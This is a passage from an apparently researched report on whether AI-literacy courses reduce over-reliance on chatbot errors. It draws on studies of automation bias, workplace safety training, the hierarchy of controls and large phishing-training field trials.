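Respondents disliked notices telling them that AI can make mistakes, which most of them knew, and preferred notices that told them to double-check. Several wanted to know how to do that. Five of the survey's authors work for Google or the Ad Council, and Google has some reason to prefer gentler warnings because it sells a chatbot. But that interest doesn't easily explain why respondents asked for instructions on checking, which most of the courses lack.

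Checking sources isn't a complete defence either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered clinical questions alone and then with a chatbot that cited its sources, and they rated whether each source supported the chatbot's answer. When the doctor had been right and the chatbot was wrong, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time if they judged that none of the sources supported the chatbot, but only 35% of the time if they judged that at least one did.

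The citation may not have caused all of the change, because a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support in the footnote. Still, these doctors had looked at the sources and gave up a correct answer. Teaching people only to check that there is a source could make such mistakes more likely. The doctors needed to ask whether the source established the claim for this patient, which takes longer and is harder to teach.

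People who are looking for errors miss many of them too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a paper about an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, experts reviewed the system's judgments, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of the wrong "yes" judgments and 40% of the wrong "no" judgments.

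When errors are rare, experts with those two rates would object mostly to correct judgments. If ten of 100 judgments were wrong, they would catch four or five of them and wrongly object to nine of the 90 correct ones, so about two out of three objections would be mistaken. Colleagues might reasonably start to ignore the experts' objections, and the experts might stop objecting. A course that raised the catch rate from 44% to 60% but also raised false alarms from 10% to 20% would make this worse, because only six of 24 objections would be correct.

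Caring more about accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on the questions. People got 27% right without AI and 9% right with it. When the researchers paid for correct answers, people using the AI got 16% right, still below the score without it. A compulsory module that urges staff to take checking seriously is a weaker incentive than money.

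### Questions built into the software

Software can interrupt people who don't stop to check an AI's output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several designs that researchers have tried, including disclaimers, highlighted passages and descriptions of the situations in which an AI tends to fail. A more intrusive design, called a cognitive forcing function, makes the user answer a question before going on. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing its explanation, but people found the most effective ones frustrating.

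Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with work much closer to supervising an agent. In each of five tasks, an AI planned a piece of office writing and wrote a draft from the plan, and the 214 participants decided whether the plan and draft were ready. Three of the tasks contained one planted error each, such as a missing step. Before deciding, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another said what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group answered no questions.

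According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but the results only partly support this. People who answered the assumptions questions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly less often than people who answered no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group, the reverse of the raw figures. The safest conclusion is that none of the questions reliably helped.

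Users also misjudged the questions, rating the what-if version as more helpful although the people who used it had the highest rate of over-reliance. As with self-rated skill, their ratings were a poor guide, and a firm that chose its software prompts based on staff preference would probably have picked the wrong one here.

Interface prompts have one clear advantage over courses: people see them while they are working, when errors occur. A clerk who took a module in March gets no reminder from it in November. But people soon start clicking past a question that appears before every draft, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants saw theirs for only about an hour. Whether people still read such questions after a month of daily use matters more than any result from a single session.

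### Why some training changed behaviour

Training succeeded in some of these experiments and failed in others, and what people practised accounts for the difference somewhat better than how long they trained. Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text helped, while doctors with 20 hours of training still followed bad advice. The French pupils practised judging replies and asking again, and two days later they asked again about twice as often as their schoolmates. The adults who learned strategies against flattery got a chatbot to copy them less closely, but they hadn't practised working out a better ranking and didn't produce one. The consultants learned to write prompts, which didn't help them when an answer contradicted the interview notes.

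This comparison is limited because the studies differ in almost everything else, including participants' age, the task, the type of error and the quality of the design. No experiment here compared reading with practice using the same people and the same errors. Until one does, the advantage of practice is a reasonable inference from a varied set of studies.

There is better evidence for one part of practice, finding out whether you were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

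People who received feedback learned which chatbot to trust. They went along with the reliable one 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people did not learn this even after several conversations. The chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

Office work often resembles the version without feedback, which weakens the employers' argument that people learn by using AI. A course is one of the few places where someone already knows which answers are wrong and can tell learners within a minute. Most of the courses described so far do not give this feedback.

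However, feedback of this kind has a limit with the chatbots people really use, which resemble the half-right chatbot more than the two extreme ones because they are right about some things and wrong about others. In the first of the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the half-right chatbot could still move people towards false answers, even though they had learned after every conversation whether it had been right. The result is tentative because only 21 participants were in that position, but it makes sense. People who learn that a tool is right half the time know how much to trust it in general, but they still can't tell whether a particular answer is right.

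To learn to catch AI errors, people need practice at finding the error in a particular answer, with feedback each time. The exercises would also have to include correct answers, in roughly the proportion that staff will see at work. A test a few weeks later would show whether people had kept the habit. None of the experiments above did all of this, although a firm could do it with some old AI drafts and an afternoon to mark them.

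## What research on workplace safety training found

Research on workplace safety training is much older than research on AI literacy training. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied lectures and hands-on practice, and some counted injuries months after the course. Most trainees were ordinary staff who had to notice a hazard while busy with something else, much like an office worker who reads an AI summary just before going home.

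### Lectures, feedback and hands-on practice

Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, pooled 95 studies covering 20,991 people and sorted the courses by how much trainees had to do. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least engaging. Step-by-step lessons and courses with feedback came next. Hands-on practice was the most engaging, along with behavioural modelling, in which trainees watch someone do a task properly and then do it themselves. The more engaging the course, the more workers learned and the fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries they had. The pattern was less clear for behaviour at work, because all three kinds of training improved it.

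Burke and colleagues saw these results as a challenge to the passive computer-based courses that public health staff were taking. The Commerce Department's guide would rank among the least engaging courses on their scale. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* repeats their best-known estimate, that the most engaging methods are about three times as effective as the least engaging.

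That estimate compares courses that different researchers ran for different workers, so part of the gap could come from the audience if, for example, firefighters tended to get the hands-on courses and typists the lectures. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* by accepting only randomised trials. They found 22 from 1996 to 2007, seven of which directly compared a more engaging course with a less engaging one.

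Robson and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's results vary. An effect of 0 means both groups did equally well, and an effect of 1 is large. In the three sound trials that measured behaviour, the more engaging course had a typical advantage of only 0.06. Three trials are very few, and two of them tested short courses on hearing protection, so their result doesn't refute Burke's. But it means the case for engagement rests mainly on comparisons between different studies.

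A smaller trial in the same review is more useful for designing an AI course. Some of its sixty American nurses took a self-paced computer program on avoiding blood-borne infections, which gave them scenarios to solve and feedback on their answers. Two months later, they followed the precautions much more closely than nurses without the training, with an effect size of 1.25. This is only one trial, but it suggests that a computer course can change behaviour if people have to solve problems and get feedback.

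In "The Dread Factor" (2011), Burke and several of the same colleagues later asked whether engaging training matters more when the hazard is severe. They concluded that employers would gain most from highly engaging methods by using them for people in very hazardous work, most of whom were not getting such training. But *The Effects of Industry Risk Level on Safety Training Outcomes* (2022), which pooled 100 samples of workers, found that although training improved every outcome, the industry's level of risk did not have a consistent effect across those outcomes.

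If Burke is right, an employer should reserve practice time for workers such as a pharmacy assistant who uses AI to draft dosage labels, and could give a short text to someone who only polishes emails. This is an inference from research on physical hazards, and none of the AI experiments tested it. AI errors may also not cause the same dread, because people fear a machine that could cut off a finger more than a summary that could give a customer the wrong date.

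### From safer behaviour to fewer injuries

Robson and colleagues found strong evidence that training changes what workers do, but insufficient evidence that it improves their health. They set the thresholds for these ratings before they saw the combined results. The typical effect on behaviour was 1.09 standard deviations, so the average trained worker did better than about 86% of untrained workers. The typical effect on injuries, illnesses and symptoms was −0.04, which is close to zero.

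Two of the trials show the gap. Staff in Danish care homes, whose hands are often wet, learned how to protect their skin. They followed the advice more than untrained colleagues did (an effect of 0.42), but their skin was hardly better five months later (0.05). In American supermarkets, staff practiced for 15 minutes with the knives they used to open boxes. A year later the effect on injuries was 0.06, with a much larger margin of error.

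Injuries are hard to study because they are rare. If a course cut the share of workers hurt each year from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 workers in each group to detect the difference reliably. The median trial in the review had 209 people in total, so the trials could easily have missed a real benefit. Small trial size is a weaker explanation for the results on sore necks and irritated skin, which are common enough for a small trial to detect a change. Training did little for those either. Robson and colleagues recommend that employers keep training their staff but not expect large effects on health.

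*How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 157 studies and found the same decline. The last column of the table is a rough conversion that assumes results follow a bell curve. A figure of 50% would mean training made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the course | 0.92 | 82% |
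| Learning | 1.18 | 88% |
| Use of the skills on the job | 0.61 | 73% |
| Safety of the organisation | 0.20 | 58% |
| Workers' health and well-being | 0.15 | 56% |

An employer that only gave its staff a quiz would be measuring the largest effect in the table and learning little about the smallest.

Bisbey and colleagues also found that training generally had weaker effects when it aimed to protect people outside the organisation instead of its own employees. This is a concern for AI literacy programs, because the people harmed by AI errors are often customers, tenants or patients.

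Far fewer researchers have counted injuries than have tested trainees' knowledge. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a summary of 53 earlier reviews, reports that only three of 90 evaluations of training to improve safety performance measured accident or injury rates. The briefing rightly adds that a lack of evidence that a measure works is not evidence that it fails.

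*In Search of Concrete Outcomes* is a review of 35 studies of safety training, limited to those that reported injuries. Injuries fell significantly in 17 of them, and most of the courses in those 17 either used methods other than lectures or were part of a larger program. Most of the 35 studies had weaknesses that could bias their results. The review warns employers not to rely on lectures alone.

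Studies that compare trained and untrained workers give much more favorable results. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* found that, among 755 young workers in France, those who had safety lessons at school were injured about half as often as the others. In the six studies pooled in *Impact of personal protective equipment in preventing occupational injuries*, the odds of injury were 1.81 times as high for workers without safety training. (The paper's text describes this as "two and a half times more likely", which is above the upper end of its own margin of error, 2.32.) Nobody assigned these workers to training at random. A firm that trains its staff probably also repairs its machines, so some of the apparent benefit of the lessons may come from better employers. Any survey in which people with AI training report fewer mishaps will have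 the same problem.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists don't start with training when they find a hazard. They work through a ranking called the hierarchy of controls, which puts the most dependable measures first. *Workplace interventions to reduce the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a review of protection against Covid-19 at work, gives the order as elimination and substitution, then engineering controls, then administrative controls, and finally personal protective equipment. A print shop with a paper guillotine, a heavy blade that cuts a stack of paper at one stroke, would go through them like this:

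1. Elimination: order the paper already cut to size, so that nobody needs the guillotine.
2. Substitution: replace it with a trimmer whose small blade sits inside a housing.
3. Engineering controls: fit a guard over the blade, and two buttons so far apart that the blade only falls when both of the operator's hands are on them.
4. Administrative controls: train the operators, put up a warning sign, and allow only two people to use the machine.
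5. Personal protective equipment: hand out cut-resistant gloves.

Training comes fourth because it works only if a person does the right thing every time. An operator who makes 200 cuts a day and remembers the safe routine 999 times out of 1,000 will still lapse about once a week. The two buttons work equally well at the start and end of a night shift.

Research on accidents broadly supports the ranking. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found moderate to strong effects for programs that combined several measures at the organisational level or across levels, particularly when they included engineering controls. Some programs that tried to improve safety communication through feedback or leadership training had more modest effects. In a Sociology Lens summary, *If you want to prevent accidents at work*, the reviewers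 advise employers to consider social, cultural and organisational factors before individual ones. The review had too few studies of each kind to check for publication bias, the tendency to publish successes and shelve failures, so the size of these effects is less certain than their order.

Training is still useful, even though it ranks fourth. An operator who doesn't know why the guillotine has two buttons may tape one down to work faster. Training also covers hazards that nobody has yet found a way to guard against. But an employer that offers only a course has chosen the fourth-best option without considering the first three, and most of the AI programs covered so far consist of a course. The Commerce Department is a partial exception because it also has a list of approved systems and advises limiting an AI tool's permissions.

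### Whether the skill survives on the job

Safety researchers call the use of new skills at work after a course *transfer*. Bisbey and colleagues estimated that training affects transfer about half as much as it affects learning. Some of the loss is due to forgetting. In *Generalizability of Total Worker Health® Online Training for Young Workers*, trainees knew more after an online safety course but had kept only part of that gain by the follow-up. This is one reason *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Employers and H&S Services* repeats the advice of Blume and colleagues to test people right after training and again much later.

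Repeating training may help. In one trial reviewed by Robson and colleagues, German nursing students attended seven sessions on skin care over three years, while a comparison group got a single information sheet. The course had an effect size of 0.60 on the students' skin, which is unusually large for a health outcome. The trial can't show whether repetition, practice or extra hours made the difference.

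A Swedish trial hints at how much supervisors matter. Researchers measured ergonomic and other working conditions in 36 groups of office staff, then gave the results to each employee individually, to the supervisor only, or to the whole group together. Six months later, the effects on behaviour were 0.95 and 1.09 for individual feedback, 1.35 and 1.71 for supervisor feedback, and 1.98 and 2.36 for group feedback. The margins of error are wide enough that this order could be due to chance, and staff reported their own behaviour. Staff given any of the three kinds of feedback reported no fewer aches than untrained staff. Still, telling only the supervisor seems to have worked at least as well as telling each employee, which is relevant to a firm that plans to send an AI module to 5,000 people and nothing to their managers.

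*Safety climate* is, roughly, the staff's shared sense of whether their employer really puts safety ahead of speed. Researchers often measure it, but the Lloyd's Register Foundation points out that they have no agreed definition. Staff form this sense mostly from small events. If a manager praises the assistant who cleared 40 summaries by noon and sighs at the one who cleared 25 because she checked the originals, the rest of the office will learn that speed comes first, whatever the course taught them.

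Reporting depends on the same thing. An employee who finds that an AI-drafted letter gave a customer the wrong date can correct it quietly or report it. If reporting it leads to an awkward meeting, most people will correct it quietly, and the next clerk will make the same mistake with the same tool. An employer that makes reporting safe should expect reported errors to rise at first, which would not mean that the course had failed.

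Robson and colleagues include one trial that bears directly on reporting. Staff in 47 Swedish health-care workplaces recorded violent incidents, and some workplaces also held regular discussions of them. The results slightly favoured the workplaces without the discussions, but dropout was so high and uneven that the trial is very weak evidence. Stephenson, in *The Effectiveness of Workplace Training*, lists the factors that affect transfer among the questions that need more research. The case for supervisors and safe reporting in AI work is therefore inferred from incomplete research, and none of the AI experiments tested either.

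### Practising with an automated aid that fails

Psychologists in Berlin have come closest to connecting safety training with automation bias. Their participants, mostly engineering students, spent hours learning to find faults by hand in a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. They then ran the simulation with an automated aid. When something broke, such as a valve, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed on screen for only ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks to keep them busy.

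Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave half of their 24 trainees an aid that sometimes named the wrong fault. They told the other half only that the aid might fail. In the test that followed, the trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that these trainees were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

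Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses faults. During training, half of a new set of participants used an aid that missed two of ten faults. After each 20-minute unit, an experimenter told this group how many faults they had spotted. All participants had been told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In the test, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed a third.

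| | Warned only | Warned, and met silent failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the fault the first time the aid stayed silent | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the fault the second time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

Practice with silent failures made people much better at noticing silent failures but no better at rejecting a wrong answer. The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference in the first row is too large to attribute to chance. In the second row, the group that had only heard a warning caught up after a single real failure, so missing one fault seems to have taught them about as much as the training had taught the others. It is safer for that first miss to happen in a simulator, because in a clinic it could harm a patient.

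Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people rely on. In a chatbot's summary, a false statement is roughly like a wrong diagnosis, and an omission is roughly like an alarm that fails to sound. A course that plants only false statements may therefore not teach people to notice omissions. This is an inference, because a chatbot is not an alarm system and nobody in these experiments used a chatbot.

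In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey again tested how people respond to wrong diagnoses, with 88 students. All had heard the warning to always cross-check a diagnosis before accepting it. Half then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the aid diagnosed the next five or 20 faults correctly before making a mistake at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had.

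These students were much less likely to be fooled than those in the earlier experiment, perhaps because Reichenbach and colleagues accepted only people who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. If so, knowing how to do the job protects people at least as well as knowing about automation.

Eleven students in all followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading that proved it wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in. An employer can't assume that staff read a source document just because records show they opened it.

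*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, is more pessimistic than the experiments. It concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also links complacency to handling several tasks at once, as people do in most offices. This is consistent with the experiments if "prevented" means prevented completely, since two of the 44 forewarned students still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The tests also took place soon after the failure, so they can't show whether the extra care lasts for a month. Trust in the aid had already begun to recover after about ten correct diagnoses.

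### Rebuilding a slide that says "always verify"

In the Berlin experiments, the groups that most often followed bad advice or missed faults had received a true and sensible warning, roughly what many AI courses provide. Assistants at the letting agency in the UK example use a chatbot to summarise property inspection reports for landlords, and their training slide tells them to always verify the output. The agency could turn that warning into a lesson.

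The agency would start by having each assistant summarise one report without AI, so that they know what a good summary contains. It would then give them 12 AI summaries with the reports they came from. Eight would be correct, and each of the other four would contain one error:

- The boiler has passed, when the inspector never got into the cupboard.
- The repair estimate is £810, when the report gives £180.
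- The summary leaves out a broken smoke alarm.
- The assistant's prompt asked the chatbot to confirm that the flat is in good order, and the summary plays down the damp in the bedroom.

The assistants would have about four minutes for each summary, close to what they have on a working day. For every claim about safety or money, they would write down the page and line of the report that supports it, since they could open the report without reading it. After each summary, they would learn whether they were right and, if not, see the line they missed. The agency would count both the errors they caught and the correct summaries they rejected. An assistant who caught three of the four errors and rejected one of the eight good summaries would know much better how to improve than one who scored 90% on a quiz.

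A third of the summaries in this exercise contain errors, which is probably far more than the assistants will see at work. At a realistic rate, say one in 50, most people would finish without seeing an error. The agency could plant many errors in the first session, tell the assistants the true rate if it knows it, and use a long, mostly correct batch for the follow-up six weeks later. Otherwise the lesson may produce the blanket suspicion seen in Estonia.

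Assistants who find an error would report it on the agency's real form to a named colleague, who would reply. The next session would use some of the reported errors. The table shows how much support each part of the lesson has.

| Part of the lesson | Evidence from safety or automation research | Tested in the AI experiments described earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand first | The Berlin participants all did, so nobody compared it with skipping the step | No |
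| Plant errors of several kinds | Practice with one kind of failure didn't protect against another | Not in this form; the French pupils practised only with weak replies |
| Give feedback on each answer | The nurses' computer course included it and worked | Yes, but it taught people which chatbot to trust more than which answer |
| Repeat after some weeks | Knowledge fades, and the nursing students' repeated sessions helped | No |
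| Report errors to a named person | Weak and inconclusive | No |

#### The controls around the lesson

If the agency worked through the hierarchy of controls before writing the lesson, it would have less to teach. To eliminate the hazard, it could keep AI off the safety page and paste in the inspector's own table of what passed, what failed and what nobody could inspect. The boiler error then couldn't happen, however tired the assistant was. To substitute something safer, it could replace the chatbot's free text with a template that fills itself from the fields of the inspection form.

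The engineering controls would deal with the agent and the private data. The agency could let the agent draft an email to the landlord but not send it. It could also have its software remove the tenant's phone number and health note before any text reaches the chatbot. This would keep the health note out without relying on a course to persuade every assistant to omit it every time.

A second check is an administrative control, although the software can enforce it by holding the email until a colleague approves it. A colleague who sees the summary first is likely to find it convincing, so the agency should have that person read the safety page and write down what it contains before comparing it with the summary. This procedure follows from what is known about automation bias, but no direct test supports it here. It also takes time, so the agency would probably use it only for information about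 safety and money, and send the description of the kitchen after one check.

Personal protective equipment has no close counterpart. The nearest is attaching the full inspection report to every email, so that a landlord who doubts the summary can check it.

These controls cover data leaks and unwanted actions much better than false statements. A machine guard can keep a hand away from a blade without stopping the blade from cutting, but no guard can block only a chatbot's false sentences, because the same process produces the true ones and they look alike. Employers can keep AI out of the writing that matters most, but they still depend on readers to catch errors in the rest. Training ranks low in the hierarchy of controls for good reason, but it may be one of the few controls left for fabricated output.

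### How far the comparison holds

If safety training teaches people to recognise danger on sight, that skill may not carry over to AI errors. Physical hazards are visible and stable: an operator can see the guillotine's blade, and it will be in the same place next year. AI errors are rare and read as smoothly as correct answers, and the kinds of error change when a supplier releases a new model.

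Many workplace hazards are invisible too, however, such as radiation and odourless chemical vapours. Robson and colleagues' trials include courses on pesticides, noise that slowly destroys hearing, and viruses in blood. The nurses who did so well after a computer course could not tell which patients' blood was infected, so they learned to take the same precautions with everyone, much as AI users are told to "always verify".

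This reply answers part of the objection. Training can work for invisible hazards, so invisibility alone can't be why AI courses would fail. But the nurses' rule works because gloves take a few seconds to put on, while checking every sentence of an AI summary can take as long as writing it. Radiation workers also have badges that record the dose they can't see, but office workers have no such instrument for detecting invented citations. The closest thing is the source document, which helps only if somebody reads it.

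Serious workplace accidents, like AI errors, can be rare, which is why so few safety researchers have managed to measure them. An assistant who sends 20 AI-written summaries a week, with an error in one of every 50, would encounter an error about every two and a half weeks and often not find out. Employers can test whether staff catch AI errors by planting false figures in practice documents, without risk to anyone and often enough to get a reliable count of how many are caught, whereas a safety instructor can't leave a live cable on the floor to see who notices.

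CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that over-reliance on automated systems has already harmed users and bystanders, in cases ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Burke's argument for engaging training is stronger for work where over-reliance can cause such harm, even though the person using the system is usually not the one in danger.

The strongest part of the objection is that a chatbot can change overnight, unlike the print shop's guillotine. A lesson on today's typical errors goes out of date, as the Labor Department's advice to look for strange hands in AI pictures already has. The remedy is to teach people to check the output against the source, and to keep the examples current. Each time the supplier changes the chatbot, the letting agency could run its 12 old reports through it again, drop the errors that no longer occur from the lesson and add any new ones.

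## What phishing training shows about mass online courses

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or typing a password into a fake page. A payroll clerk might get an email about a new holiday policy, apparently from human resources, with a link to a criminal's copy of the company login page. Many employers now send their staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks. Security teams can therefore expose staff to a harmless copy of the hazard on an ordinary working day, which safety instructors can't do.

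Those records are useful here because the training resembles many AI courses. It is usually compulsory, online, repeated every year and given to everyone, and the Commerce Department's AI course has much the same format. Much of it exists because of rules such as US health privacy law, which requires security awareness training (Rozema and Davis, 2025, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*). It also prepares people for something uncommon that looks normal. A fake email, like an invented footnote, succeeds when a busy reader sees nothing odd about it.

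### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

The most informative trial was at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in 2023. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees. They first presented the results at a security conference in May 2025, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

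The hospital randomly assigned its employees to five groups. Anyone in the control group who clicked on a fake email saw only an error page. People in the other four groups who clicked landed on a training page, which was either a page of tips or an exercise with questions. Each came in a general version and a version about the email that had just fooled the person.

Across the hospital's ten emails, the trained groups clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made far more difference than the training. A notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

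People spent little time on the training page, which helps to explain the small gap. Depending on the type of page, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, although browser settings that block the timer may account for some of these. More than three quarters of sessions ended within a minute. Employees reached the end and clicked the confirmation button in only 24% of sessions.

People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who were given exercises but never finished one. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence of real learning, because people who finished the page of tips did no better than people who left it. But finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing the tips meant only clicking a button at the bottom, so the people who finished the exercise were probably more careful to begin with. The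 researchers leave open whether the benefit would extend to everyone else.

The hospital's yearly security course resembles most AI literacy courses more closely than these pages do. It consists of videos and quizzes, and every employee must take it. In an average month 84% of staff were up to date, but people who had finished the course within the past 30 days clicked about as often as people who were overdue. Because the course was mandatory, the trial had no untrained comparison group, and the course may have given everyone some lasting protection. But earlier studies found that knowledge from such training fades within months, so if the course worked, recent trainees should have clicked less often.

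### Seventeen fewer clicks per thousand

A gap of 1.7 points means 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 employees sent a phishing email. Averaged over the ten emails, about 138 of every 1,000 untrained employees clicked, compared with roughly 120 of every 1,000 trained employees. For the vacation email, the difference was only about three clicks per 1,000, and slightly more trained than untrained employees clicked on the Outlook email.

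An attacker may need only one employee's password to get into a company's systems, so seventeen fewer clicks may help less than they would if each click did separate, limited damage. If each person clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an email to 20 people, that is about 95% without training and 92% with it.

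These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because not every click gives an attacker a password. Still, Rozema and Davis cite an estimate that one phishing campaign cost the casino company MGM Resorts $100 million.

### A training page that seems to have backfired

An earlier trial had worse results for training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich worked with a large company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw an optional training page, designed by a specialist firm to industry standards, after falling for an email, and the other half saw nothing. The first group clicked 3,593 times, and the second clicked 3,087 times.

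Questionnaire responses suggest one possible reason. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence at a US university in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a study of 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 staff. Of the people who had clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for them, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked got a training page, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. They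 suspect that a mistake without consequences makes people bolder.

An AI course could have the same side effect. Someone who has earned a badge for safe use of AI may check less because they assume their employer has vetted the tool. None of the AI experiments described earlier tested for this.

### Why some studies find larger benefits

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, pooled 69 studies and found a substantial overall benefit of 0.75 standard deviations. The effect was 1.02 on knowledge and attitudes but only 0.36 on behaviour, where the margin of error included zero. Safety training showed a similar gap between what people learned and what they did. The researchers last searched for studies in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, so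 the review doesn't include the San Diego results.

The setting matters as well as the measure. Laboratory volunteers set aside time for the lesson, and in one study that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent 15 minutes on it. A nurse who clicks on a fake email between patients closes the training page. Laboratory results therefore show what training can do for people who pay attention, which an employer can't assume its staff will do.

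Time since training probably explains some of the difference too. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, returned to a Swiss company and sent 4,554 employees three fake emails within about six weeks. This time training helped. Among staff who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group entered login details on all three fake sites, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page. But a warning email with no lesson did about as well, at 1.5%. It warned that another failure would mean compulsory training, and the employee's manager received a copy.

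The researchers conclude that the benefit came from the reminder and that the content added little. In interviews, nearly all the employees who had seen the page said they hadn't gone through it, and those who had read it already knew the rules. One interviewee said they didn't look closely because they got so much work email: "You just click: Next, next, next". A reminder wears off, which may be why emails two weeks apart showed a benefit and emails spread over 15 months didn't.

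Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report the most encouraging field result. In 20 European companies with about 1,300 staff, anyone who fell for a fake email had to finish a short course before returning to regular work. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5% of emails in January to about 4.2% by the end of the year. However, the study had no untrained group, and the emails varied from month to month. One template fooled 36% of recipients and others fooled nobody, so easier emails alone could explain the drop.

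Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the feedback. But in the 15-month Swiss trial, where half the staff never saw a training page, 69% of those who clicked once never clicked again. Most people who make one mistake in a short series of tests don't make a second, whether or not they receive training.

| Study | Staff | Training | Untrained group | Result |
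|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Page after a click, free to close | Yes | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | 14,733 | Page after a click, free to close | Yes | More clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | 4,554 | Page or warning email after a failure | Yes | Fewer repeated failures with either |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Compulsory course beforehand | Yes, but only 462 people | No reliable difference |
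| Tóth and colleagues | About 1,300 | Compulsory course after a failure | No | Unsafe actions halved |

Compulsory training, a possible remedy for inattention, did not reduce clicks on fake emails when Rozema and Davis tested it at a US financial technology firm. About 6,000 employees had to watch lectures and pass a quiz, and another 6,000 also had to do interactive exercises on sample emails. The firm checked that they had finished. The lecture group then clicked on 10.6% of fake emails and the exercise group on 10.4%, compared with 9.8% for the control group.

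The control group was too small to rule out a benefit as modest as San Diego's. The comparison between the two large groups is more reliable, and by a rough calculation, the exercises reduced clicks by at most about one percentage point. That makes it less likely that San Diego could have got its 19% improvement from everyone by making them finish.

### What reports and filters caught

The Swiss company got much better results from a button that let employees report a suspicious email with one click. Of the 14,733 employees in the trial, 4,260 used it at least once, and they were still reporting at a steady rate after 15 months. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between eight and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably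 arrive within five minutes.

One report can protect everyone else, because the security team can then delete the email from other inboxes. In the last five months of the trial, the company traced reports to 252 real phishing campaigns, which included 28,830 emails in total. About a third of the reports were wrong, but the system could tolerate these mistakes because software sorted the reports first and left about 1.5 emails a day for a person to examine.

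Reports don't always come in time. At the financial technology firm, the first report came before the first click for nine of the 17 emails that drew both. Training doesn't reliably produce more reports, and a prize of chocolates for reporting made no difference in the 2024 Swiss trial. Replying to people who reported real threats seems to encourage them to report again. At the US university, training pages that asked people to report suspicious emails largely removed the extra clicking that Hydari and colleagues found after people failed a phishing test.

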